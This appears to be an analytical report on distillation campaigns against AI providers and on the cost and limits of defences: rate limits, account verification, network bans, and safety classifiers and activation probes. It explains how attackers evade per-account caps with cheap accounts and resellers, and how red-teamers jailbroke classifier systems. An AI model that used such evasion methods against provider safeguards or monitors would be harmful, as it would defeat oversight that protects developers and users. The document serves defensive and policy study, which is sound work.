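The full traces helped in every row. Students also learned skills from them that carried over from defensive work to attacks, which is why OpenAI treats the traces as a safety matter as well as a trade secret. But reinforcement learning helped more. A student model trained on summaries with a little reinforcement learning scored 26.2% and 30.6% on the two tests, while one trained on full traces without reinforcement learning scored 20.3% and 13.3%. When both students had reinforcement learning and a small reasoning budget of about 16,000 tokens, the one trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench, 18.0% to 13.6%.

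Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that researchers usually test defences immediately after distillation, as if the copier would then stop training. When they followed distillation with reinforcement learning, data that anyone could easily get from current APIs improved a student's reasoning as much as the full hidden traces did. They conclude that a defence probably fails if it leaks enough for a copier to roughly reconstruct the reasoning.

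The two results conflict on whether a gap remains. The amount of reinforcement learning may explain some of the difference, since OpenAI used only a little. OpenAI plans to repeat the experiment with other student models and training methods. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* notes that researchers also disagree on how much distillation and reinforcement learning each contribute when used alone. In either case, hiding the traces shifts some of the copier's costs from queries to computing. That is a real burden for Chinese developers, who have limited access to advanced chips, but a much smaller one than discovering the skills from scratch.

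### The campaigns alleged in 2026

Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in February 2026. It attributed more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three allegedly wanted skills in which Claude was strong. MiniMax concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. Moonshot also targeted these, along with data analysis, computer vision and computer use, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek had Claude solve reasoning tasks and grade answers, and asked it for politically safe replies to questions about subjects such as dissidents and party leaders.

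Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Copying that begins this soon leaves the developer very little time in which only its own customers benefit from an improvement.

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in the attributions. It cited network addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with MiniMax's public product plans. Outsiders can't check most of this, because the records are Anthropic's. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it used the same announcement to present the campaigns as a reason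 for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge. In exchanges with referees that *Nature* published alongside the R1 paper in September 2025, its researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by other companies' AI. The reply doesn't address Anthropic's later allegations about Claude.

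In July 2026 the dispute moved to Kimi K3, a new Moonshot model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, claimed Moonshot had built a special platform to distill American models on a large scale and had used it on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The same newspaper's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reported that China rejected the accusation and said its AI industry had progressed independently.

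华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reported that Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied with a joke about the timing. Xia said Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a Guinness record by researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days.

Xia's point is strong evidence against any claim that K3 as a whole is a copy of Fable, but weaker evidence against the claim that Fable's answers contributed to the last stage of training. A few hundred accounts could easily collect a million exchanges in five days, or about 139 a minute, and supervised fine-tuning on the results can be quick. The dates alone aren't enough to establish whether Moonshot did this.

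In *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, 李 (2026) reported that Huang Zhenxin, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, denied rumours that K3 was a distilled model and credited its original architecture. According to the same article, Dean Ball of OpenAI conceded that distillation could not account for K3's performance. His concession carries some weight because he was attacking the model at the time, arguing that open-weight models reduce the rewards of frontier research. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reported that other researchers complained that the US claims of IP theft lacked evidence, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

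In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI followed with a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, bringing the number of accused companies to six. The agencies alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They believe that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knows about it.

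The advisory names the American models that each developer allegedly used, and some of the entries don't fit the dates. The agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, and they date R1 to early 2025. The public release dates are as follows:

| Model | Public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | December 2024 |
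| **DeepSeek-R1** | January 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not exact product names. DeepSeek couldn't have trained the original R1 model on the public version of any model listed below R1 in the table.

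The agencies may also have meant the revised versions of V3 that DeepSeek released in March and August 2025 and the revised R1 it released in May, which would explain part of the discrepancy. But GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all came out after the alleged copying period ended in mid-2025, so either the period or the list is wrong. DeepSeek could still have used GPT-4o, which was available in time, but these errors make the advisory a poor source for which models were trained on the outputs of which others.

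Its list for Moonshot is also a problem because it includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose answers a developer can train on without querying OpenAI. The agencies also say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for internal software work. That may have broken Anthropic's rules on access from China, but using a tool to write software isn't the same as training a model on the tool's output.

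OpenAI added its own accusation at the end of September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an attempt, beginning in early July, to extract protected reasoning. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI said it had fully stopped the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. As 日本時事新聞 notes, the 16,000 prompts were attempts, so the number of traces obtained could be much lower.

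OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot and said it was unclear whether the rest was related. Johnson notes that OpenAI declined to give technical evidence for the attribution "for security reasons".

This campaign's cost structure is very different from those Anthropic described. It averaged four prompts per user over the two days, compared with about 670 exchanges per account in Anthropic's totals. At 3.3 cents a prompt, the 16,000 prompts would cost about $530. If each account cost $5, as in the earlier invented example, the 4,000 accounts would cost $20,000. An attacker would spend so much more on accounts than on prompts only if a successful query was worth much more than an ordinary answer, which fits the high value both sides seem to place on reasoning traces.

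### What 16 million exchanges would cost

Anthropic did not publish what the campaigns cost, but a rough estimate is possible. In February 2026, its mid-priced Claude Sonnet models cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If an average exchange had 1,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, it would cost 0.3 cents for input and 3 cents for output, so 16 million exchanges would cost $528,000. With Claude Opus 4.5, at $5 and $25 per million tokens, they would cost $880,000.

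The length of the exchanges is the weakest assumption. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom CNAS cites, estimates that the campaigns extracted 150 to 400 billion tokens, or about 9,400 to 25,000 per exchange. That is three to eight times the 3,000 assumed here. Longer exchanges are plausible because a programming agent may read many files and take many steps to finish one task. With the same proportions of input and output, Lambert's range raises the Sonnet bill to $1.65 million to $4.4 million.

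| Alleged copier | Exchanges | Cost at 3,000 tokens each | Cost at 25,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | $5,000 | $41,000 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | $112,000 | $935,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | $429,000 | $3.6 million |

The real bills could be lower. Most of the tokens programming agents use are input, and if nine-tenths of Lambert's tokens were input, his range would cost $630,000 to $1.7 million. Batch discounts, discounts for repeated input, and flat-rate subscriptions would lower the cost further. The 24,000 accounts would add $120,000 at the hypothetical price of $5 each, which is less than a quarter of the smaller query bill.

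This is a small fraction of the cost of a frontier model. CNAS puts the cost of the training runs needed to measure distillation's effect at hundreds of millions of dollars today. If a run costs $200 million, the copying bill is between 0.3% and 2.2% of that. The bill understates the full cost of a copy, though, because whoever buys the answers still has to pre-train a base model or obtain one.

Post-training budgets are a better comparison, and the answers look fairly expensive next to them. In *MiniMax-M1* (2025), MiniMax reported that the full reinforcement learning of its earlier reasoning model cost $534,700 in rented chips. The 13 million exchanges attributed to MiniMax would cost 80% of that sum at the shorter length and almost seven times that sum at the longer one. DeepSeek put the equivalent cost for R1 at $294,000, on top of the cost of the base model. Its alleged exchanges with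 Claude would have cost between 2% and 14% of that $294,000.

DeepSeek reported that training V3 cost about $5.6 million. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) notes that this figure persuaded markets that a frontier model could be cheap. In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI call it misleading because it omits the true cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had disclosed in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. But including the price of paying for another model's answers would hardly change the total. At 3.3 cents each, DeepSeek would have needed about 170 million exchanges to double it, over a thousand times as many as Anthropic alleges. The agencies' objection makes more sense if "true cost" includes what American companies spent on developing the models that gave the answers.

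The low price also creates a problem for one of CNAS's main arguments, which is that well-funded firms in a fiercely competitive market would be making a remarkable mistake if distillation weren't helping them. CNAS relies partly on this argument because, as it acknowledges, nobody outside these companies can measure how much distillation helped. A proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data. Chinese models' strength in science and programming is consistent with copying, but also with companies choosing to work hardest on useful skills.

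A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training can risk $500,000 on answers that may turn out to be useless, so the purchase is weak evidence that it gained much. The argument would be persuasive if the campaigns had cost $100 million. MiniMax's alleged switch to a new Claude model within a day is better evidence, since it suggests that somebody there was watching the results and wanted more.

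Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. If a copier could make up for that only by sending more queries, the $528,000 bill would rise to between $5.3 million and $53 million. A company with a frontier training budget could still afford $5.3 million, but $53 million would fund a good deal of its own research.

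## How far do rate limits and account checks raise the price?

A provider can make probing more expensive without evaluating any queries, by limiting how much each account can send and making accounts harder to get. These measures affect two terms in the attacker's costs, the price of an account (*a*) and the number of queries it lasts (*b*).

### How a rate limit works

A common kind of rate limit, called a token bucket, works like a bucket of permits. These "tokens" are the permits, not word fragments, and each request uses one. Suppose the bucket holds 10 permits and gains one a second until it is full. A customer who sends 15 requests at once gets 10 answers and five errors, and after five seconds has enough permits for the other five. In *t* seconds, the customer can get at most 10 + *t* requests answered, or 70 in a minute and 3,610 in an hour.

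Anthropic says in *Rate limits* that its API refills a customer's allowance continuously, and that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second. If the count instead reset every minute, a customer could send 60 requests in the last second of one minute and 60 more in the first second of the next.

Providers usually limit several things at once. In the lowest of Anthropic's three published sets of limits, an organisation using Claude Fable 5.2 may send 4,000 requests and 500,000 input tokens a minute and receive 100,000 output tokens. With the sample query of 1,000 tokens in and 500 out, an attacker would reach the output limit first, at 200 queries a minute, so an attack of 10,000 queries would take 50 minutes. The lowest paid tier in OpenAI's *Rate limits* allows a million tokens a minute on its Astra models. If input and output both count, that is enough for about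 667 sample queries a minute, and the same attack would take 15 minutes.

A delay of an hour will rarely change an attacker's mind. Monthly spending caps are a tighter constraint, at least on the lower tiers:

| Provider and tier | How an organisation gets there | Monthly cap | Sample queries at 2.8 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Start | Usage history and standing | $500 | 17,900 |
| Anthropic, Build | Usage history and standing | $1,000 | 35,700 |
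| Anthropic, Scale | Usage history and standing | $200,000 | 7.1 million |
| OpenAI, Build | $5 of credit bought | $500 | 17,900 |
| OpenAI, Launch | $100 of credit bought | $5,000 | 179,000 |
| OpenAI, Grow | $500 of credit bought | $200,000 | 7.1 million |

OpenAI automatically moves an organisation to a higher usage tier when its total purchases reach the threshold. Someone who buys $280 of credit for 10,000 queries passes the $100 threshold, so the purchase also raises their rate limit. At Anthropic, deposits and purchases don't move a customer to a higher tier, according to *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, and some new organisations start on an Evaluation tier with limits below the published ones. An Anthropic account with a long, clean history is therefore worth more than a new one, and its owner loses more if Anthropic closes it.

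Both companies also limit how quickly traffic may grow. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, so growing tenfold takes about an hour and a half. This limit can affect a start-up with a successful launch as well as an attacker. Anthropic exempts batch processing from its equivalent limit and accepts up to 100,000 requests in one batch.

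### One attacker, many accounts

All these caps apply per account or per organisation. An attacker with 50 accounts gets 50 times the allowance, so the caps restrain attackers only if accounts are scarce.

Computer scientists call this the Sybil problem, after *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002). The paper is about peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store copies of the same file so that no single failure can destroy it. Ten copies offer little protection if one person secretly owns all ten computers. Douceur proved that, without a central authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different person, one person can always present more than one identity, except under conditions that are unrealistic for a large system.

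Two strangers can show directly that they are different people only by doing something that one of them couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same moment. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with a thousand times that participant's resources can pass as a thousand people. If the checks happen at different times, the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another on the same computer and pass as any number of people. Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers doesn't help either. If three vouchers are enough, an attacker with three accepted false identities can use them to admit any number of others.

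Douceur found a partial exception in storage. A checker can ask each identity to store a large file and repeatedly request parts of it, which stops an attacker from using the same disk space for several identities. A refundable deposit would have a similar effect on a model endpoint, since money held against one account isn't available for another. A puzzle at sign-up wouldn't have this effect, because customers join at different times and an attacker could use the same computer for each account. The puzzle would also have to be easy enough for a student to solve on an old phone, so a company with many servers could easily solve large numbers of them.

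The provider can act as the central authority, but it has never met its customers, so it mostly relies on phone companies, banks and governments to tell them apart. Douceur warned that a system that relies on outside certification in this way is vulnerable to changes in the source it relies on. If an endpoint accepts a phone number as proof of a separate person, a fake identity costs about as much as a phone number.

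### Why per-account caps missed the reported campaigns

Anthropic alleged 16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 per account. That comes to $22 per account at the earlier estimate of 3.3 cents an exchange. Even at 25,000 tokens an exchange, the average would be about $183 per account, well below the $500 cap on Anthropic's current Start tier. An account on the lowest published limits for Claude Sonnet 5.5 could send 670 exchanges of 3,000 tokens in less than four minutes.

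If spending caps had been the only obstacle, about 1,060 accounts capped at $500 each, or three capped at $200,000 each, could have bought all 16 million exchanges in a single month. The campaigns allegedly used more than 20 times as many accounts as the $500 cap would have required. The extra accounts presumably replaced closed ones and kept each account's traffic looking ordinary.

Even a much stricter cap would have been weak protection. If each account could send only 100 exchanges a day, 24,000 accounts could send 2.4 million, and the whole collection would take a week. Making it take three months would require a cap of about seven a day, which many paying customers would reach by midday.

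A per-account cap would have been even less effective against the July 2026 campaign that OpenAI described, in which 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests in two days, an average of four each. A cap low enough to stop this would interrupt almost every honest customer's first conversation. A higher cap might catch the busiest accounts in either campaign, which sent more than the average. But to affect the rest, a provider has to limit something the accounts share, such as a payment card, or make each new account expensive.

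### What an account costs

The best public price data is for phone verification, in which a website texts a code to a new user's number. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes for other people, and the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes an index of what they charge for verification on more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial".

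These averages cover social media and commercial platforms, so they are only a guide to what a phone check adds to the price of an AI account. A paid account also needs a working payment method. Cheap verifications may also fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American accounts on Facebook, one large provider succeeded 21% of the time and another more than 90%. If the buyer also pays for failures, a 26-cent verification that works 21% of the time costs an average of $1.24 per success.

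The University of Cambridge team attributes much of this difference to the type of SIM. Platforms have learned to recognise and block many virtual numbers, while a physical SIM looks like an ordinary customer's. Physical SIMs cost more, but each can serve hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover the cost by selling verifications for popular services such as Facebook and Telegram, and sales for smaller platforms bring in extra income. If an AI provider adds a phone check, attackers may therefore be able to pass it using SIMs that vendors already run for fraud on other platforms.

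In the running example, an account price of 26 cents instead of $5 cuts the cost of the attack from $2,600 to $230.

### Resold, shared and stolen access

Many users of false accounts rely on reseller proxies to open them. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. With a $500 monthly cap on each account, it could still have spent $10 million a month, so caps of that size would hardly have restrained it. Anthropic says that these networks spread traffic over its own API and other companies' cloud platforms, and replace each account Anthropic bans. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so some of the proxies' customers there presumably want to use Claude and can't buy it directly.

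A reseller who pays list price for every query can't undercut the provider, so a cheap proxy needs a cheaper source. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's report on OpenAI's mass bans that November, suggests what those sources are. According to users, the bans fell heavily on accounts that had resold free API credit, shared team subscriptions or student discounts. They also hit subscriptions bought at low prices in Turkey, the Philippines and Egypt, and accounts that let other people use a subscription to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, as an API. Most of these sources depend on the provider charging some customers less than others for the same computation.

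Resellers' margins can be large. A $200 subscription costs as much as 7,143 sample queries through the API. If a plan allowed 20,000 such queries a month, a reseller could sell them at 1.5 cents each, a little over half the API price, and make $100 on each subscription.

A subscription whose allowance resets every five hours provides almost five allowances a day. One person working normal hours will probably use about two, but people in different time zones could share the account and use them all. Anthropic also applies a weekly limit, which caps the total no matter how many people share the account.

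An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to show which customer to bill, so queries made with a stolen key are charged to its owner. For the thief, *c* falls to zero, *a* becomes whatever the key cost to obtain, and *b* is the number of queries before somebody notices or the account reaches its cap. A stolen key allows up to 17,900 sample queries if the organisation's cap is $500, and up to 7.1 million if the cap is $200,000. Identity checks can't prevent this, because the real owner has already passed them.

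At the highest limits that Anthropic publishes for Fable 5.2, a thief could run about 1,600 sample queries a minute, at a cost of $2,700 an hour, or $129,000 over a 48-hour weekend. Customers can protect themselves by setting their own spending limits below the provider's. OpenAI offers an alert, which sends a message but lets traffic continue, and a hard limit, which stops traffic. The hard limit protects better against a thief, but it also shuts down the customer's own service if legitimate demand is higher than expected.

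### Is it better to raise *a* or lower *b*?

Accounts add *N* × *a*/*b* to the attacker's bill. Doubling the price of an account therefore has exactly the same effect as halving its life. For the running example of 10,000 queries at one cent each, the total cost is:

| Price of an account | Lasts 4 queries | Lasts 20 | Lasts 100 | Lasts 670 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.26 | $750 | $230 | $126 | $104 |
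| $5 | $12,600 | $2,600 | $600 | $175 |
| $50 | $125,100 | $25,100 | $5,100 | $846 |

Neither measure raises the price much on its own. If accounts last for 670 queries, raising their price from 26 cents to $5 each adds only $71 to the bill. Cutting the life of 26-cent accounts from 670 queries to 20 adds $126. Doing both adds almost $2,500.

A sign-up check raises the price per query much more for attackers than for honest customers, but only if the provider finds the attackers quickly. If the check costs $5 in time and trouble, a customer who sends 10,000 queries over several years pays 0.05 cents per query for it. An attacker who loses each account after 20 queries pays 25 cents per query, but one whose accounts last for 670 queries pays only about 0.75 cents.

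Prepaid credit adds more to the price per query the sooner an attacker loses the account. An attacker who buys $5 of credit and loses the account after 20 one-cent queries also loses the remaining $4.80, unless the provider refunds it. If the account lasts for 500 queries, the attacker uses all the credit and the deposit adds no extra cost.

Identity checks can raise *a* considerably. A Japanese verification costs 19 times as much as an American one, and the Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to SIM costs and photo-ID rules. But an attacker can use numbers from the cheapest country the provider accepts. Britain and the United States are among the cheap countries, and few providers could realistically refuse their numbers. In April 2025 Britain passed a law against SIM farms, the collections of SIM cards that supply this market, and the index should show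 whether enforcement raises the British price.

Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says fraudsters exploit most often. The extra checks affect only a small share of customers, but these include students and young companies that may have few documents to show.

Around 2 November 2026, OpenAI began to limit how many paid ChatGPT accounts could use the same device or payment card, 机器之心 reports. If a card and a device together cost an attacker $20, they add 20 cents to the price of each account when spread over 100 accounts, but $5 when the limit is four. That would be a large increase for an attacker who otherwise pays for only a 26-cent phone check and a cheap subscription.

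Limiting the number of accounts per card has a drawback, because it can remove evidence that links an attacker's accounts. Anthropic cited shared payment methods as one sign that the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek belonged together. If an attacker has to buy a separate card for every few accounts, fewer accounts share one, so a limit that raises *a* may also raise *b*.

### Banning whole networks

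When a provider can link accounts and close them together, each account lasts a much shorter time. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's measures against copying, says that OpenAI closes entire networks, totaling thousands or tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the pace rose markedly over the summer.

Closing linked accounts together raises the attacker's bill. Suppose each query has a 1 in 670 chance of exposing the account that sent it. If the provider closes only that account, accounts last for 670 queries on average. If the attacker runs 100 linked accounts and the provider closes all of them at the first exposure, the whole group lasts for an average of 670 queries, or 6.7 per account. At $5 an account, the running example's bill rises from $175 to about $7,560, because each exposure now closes 100 accounts instead of one, even though the provider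 is no better at spotting suspicious queries.

This assumes that discovering one account always exposes the entire group. An attacker can limit the damage by keeping accounts separate, but that requires more cards, devices and phone numbers. Bans on networks of accounts and limits per card therefore reinforce each other.

How much bans on this scale cost attackers depends on the price of replacement accounts. Replacing 10,000 closed accounts every week would cost $2.6 million a year at $5 each, but only about $135,000 at 26 cents each. A company with a frontier training budget could easily pay either sum, but a small reseller might not survive paying the larger one.

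### What the bans cost honest users

On 8 November 2026, many ChatGPT users on Reddit and Chinese developer forums reported that OpenAI had suddenly closed their accounts. Some were paying $200 a month. 每日经济新闻's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026), a report from a Chinese business newspaper, says that some users had no warning and lost access to old conversations and work files. 第一财经's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) adds that many said their use was ordinary and that OpenAI had closed their accounts because its system linked them to banned ones.

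OpenAI's support account replied that it couldn't handle appeals on a public forum. It directed users to the link in their suspension email or, if they hadn't received one, to an appeal form or the help centre. It gave no reason for the bans, and 每日经济新闻 found no announcement about them and no figure for the total number. OpenAI's help centre lists possible reasons for a suspension, including improperly sharing accounts and API keys, evading access restrictions, and failing to complete a required identity check.

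It is hard to tell how many of the complaints were justified. Resellers had an obvious reason to call themselves ordinary users, and people whose accounts survived had little reason to post. 机器之心 reports that some people who said they had never resold anything lost their accounts, including one who used the free version to read academic papers, while another user kept several personal accounts. It treats the theories about OpenAI's motives as speculation. A campaign against resellers was plausible, given the new card limits and a usage policy due on 20 November that required companies reselling model access to get approval.

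In an earlier, better-documented mistake, OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering, which means taking software apart to see how it works. After 11 days it restored the account and apologised, saying that it had never prohibited reverse engineering. On a $200 monthly plan, 11 days are worth about $73 in fees alone, and a programmer who can't reach a half-finished project may lose much more. Either loss is far above the 10 cents assumed in the running example for wrongly blocking a single request.

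When replacement accounts are this cheap, even a small rate of mistaken bans can cost honest customers more than it costs attackers to replace their accounts. If a provider closes 10,000 accounts in a week, 1% of them by mistake, and each mistake costs a customer $100, honest customers lose $10,000. Replacing the other 9,900 accounts costs attackers $49,500 at $5 each, but only about $2,600 at 26 cents. At the lower price, honest customers lose nearly four times what attackers spend on replacements, so the provider has to justify the bans by the probing they interrupt. Quick appeals would reduce the harm to honest customers, as would letting banned customers download their files. Access to those files would be of almost no use to an attacker who has already saved the model's answers.

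Google and Anthropic have faced complaints like those against OpenAI. 第一财经 cites reports that Google banned hundreds of paying subscribers for using the third-party tool OpenClaw, saying malicious use was degrading its service. It also says that Anthropic closed more than 60 legitimate paid accounts at once and cut off a company with three million users, without a specific explanation in either case.

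Stricter checks also exclude legitimate users. Some have no passport or bank card. A family that shares one computer and one card may look much like a small reseller. A dissident may have good reason not to give a foreign company a copy of an identity document, even if the company promises to delete it.

A provider can give these customers a small allowance and ask for proof of identity only when they want more. But attackers can use that allowance too. If it is 20 queries a day, 500 accounts at 26 cents each would supply the running example's 10,000 queries on the first day, for $130 plus the price of the queries. An unverified allowance works better if the provider also keeps its most sensitive models behind the identity check, as OpenAI does with its Trusted Access models, so that the cheapest accounts can't reach the models attackers value most.

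## What does detection cost, and how often is it wrong?

Rate limits and account checks make every account more expensive, including those of honest users. To act only against hostile queries, a provider has to detect them, either by screening each request and answer for forbidden content or by looking for patterns across many requests and accounts. Screening has become far cheaper since 2025, but mistakes have been harder to reduce.

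### Screening requests and answers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system used language models as classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, here harmful and harmless. One classifier read each incoming request, and another read the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway. The "constitution" was a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model turned the list into training examples, so Anthropic could cover a new danger by editing the list and generating more examples.

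Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for success. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The prototype also refused far more requests than later versions did. An improved version, which was not part of that test, blocked more than 95% of a set of automated attacks, while the model alone blocked 14%. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

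Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found new attacks on this design. Some worked because the answer looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the question. The team, also at Anthropic, switched to an "exchange classifier", which reads the two together. This took about 50% more computation, so they then looked for ways to make it cheaper:

| System | Computation, relative to the older design | Serious breaches found by testers | Refusals on real traffic |
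|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious breach is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system, and its one serious breach took 30 hours to find. 198,000 queries would cost about $5,500 at 2.8 cents each. The testers' time would cost about $87,000 at an assumed $50 an hour, about sixteen times as much.

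The table is strong evidence that the last system is cheaper, but weak evidence that it is safer. If it were no better than the older design, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 breaches on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The improvement in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests. If refusals occurred at random, a rate of 0.05% would interrupt someone who sends 100 requests a day about once every 20 days. A programming agent that makes 1,000 requests to finish one task would have a 39% chance of at least one refusal.

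### Why a cheap first filter saves so much

When a cheap filter reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a costlier one, the average cost of screening an exchange is

*s*₁ + *e* × *s*₂

where *s*₁ is the cost of the cheap filter, *s*₂ the cost of the expensive one, and *e* the share of exchanges that the provider escalates. In the system with two classifiers, the small one cost about a third as much as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier costs 1 per exchange, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, so the next saving had to come from making it cheaper.

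Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe to score text for harm. As a language model processes text, it computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for each token. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results to get the score. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds only the multiplication and addition. For a model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

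With a probe, *s*₁ is almost zero. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, so the average cost fell from 0.43 to about 0.055. This matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

The provider can also tolerate frequent false alarms from a filter that uses little compute, because each alarm leads only to another check. The probe escalated 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system refused fewer than one in a hundred of those. But if the probe misses a harmful exchange, that exchange never reaches the classifier, so the provider has to make the probe oversensitive.

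Having a second model of similar ability read all traffic could double the cost of a service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). Escalating only 5.5% of traffic to that model would add about 5.5% to the cost.

### Results from Google and Reflection AI

Kramár and colleagues built probes for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their system uses the probe's result when the score is very high or very low, and sends only the uncertain cases to a language model. One version made fewer weighted errors than the language model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since put misuse probes into its public Gemini products.

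Probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones, and training on long texts cost more than ten times as much. Kramár and colleagues found designs that worked better on long texts, but their techniques didn't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

The newest figures come from Reflection AI, an American developer. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) attached a probe with a running memory of earlier tokens to the company's Beam model. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in long agent sessions, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general language model used as a monitor. At the same setting, the probe wrongly flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions in a deliberately difficult test set, but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary programming sessions. The false positive rate therefore depends on the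 traffic as well as the filter, so a provider can't assume that a published rate will hold for its own traffic.

Alfano and colleagues report that the probe reduced the model's output by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. But that setup added a fifth graphics processor to the four that ran the model, so output per processor fell by about 20%. When the probe shared the original four, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Sharing is cheaper per unit of output, even though it reduces total output more.

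The team replayed recorded attacks on Beam to estimate how the probe would affect attackers. The share that succeeded without triggering an alert fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, which raises the average number of attempts per undetected success from 12 to 179. If each query costs 2.8 cents and each $5 account lasts for 20 queries, the cost of an undetected success rises from about $3.40 to $50. The real increase is probably smaller, because the recorded attackers could not learn from the probe's alerts. For 16 of the 88 forbidden tasks, at least one attack still succeeded undetected.

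### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose one request in 10,000 is hostile, and a filter catches 95% of hostile requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A million requests then include 100 hostile ones, and the filter catches 95 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 legitimate requests, so only 95 of roughly 1,095 flags, or about 9%, are correct.

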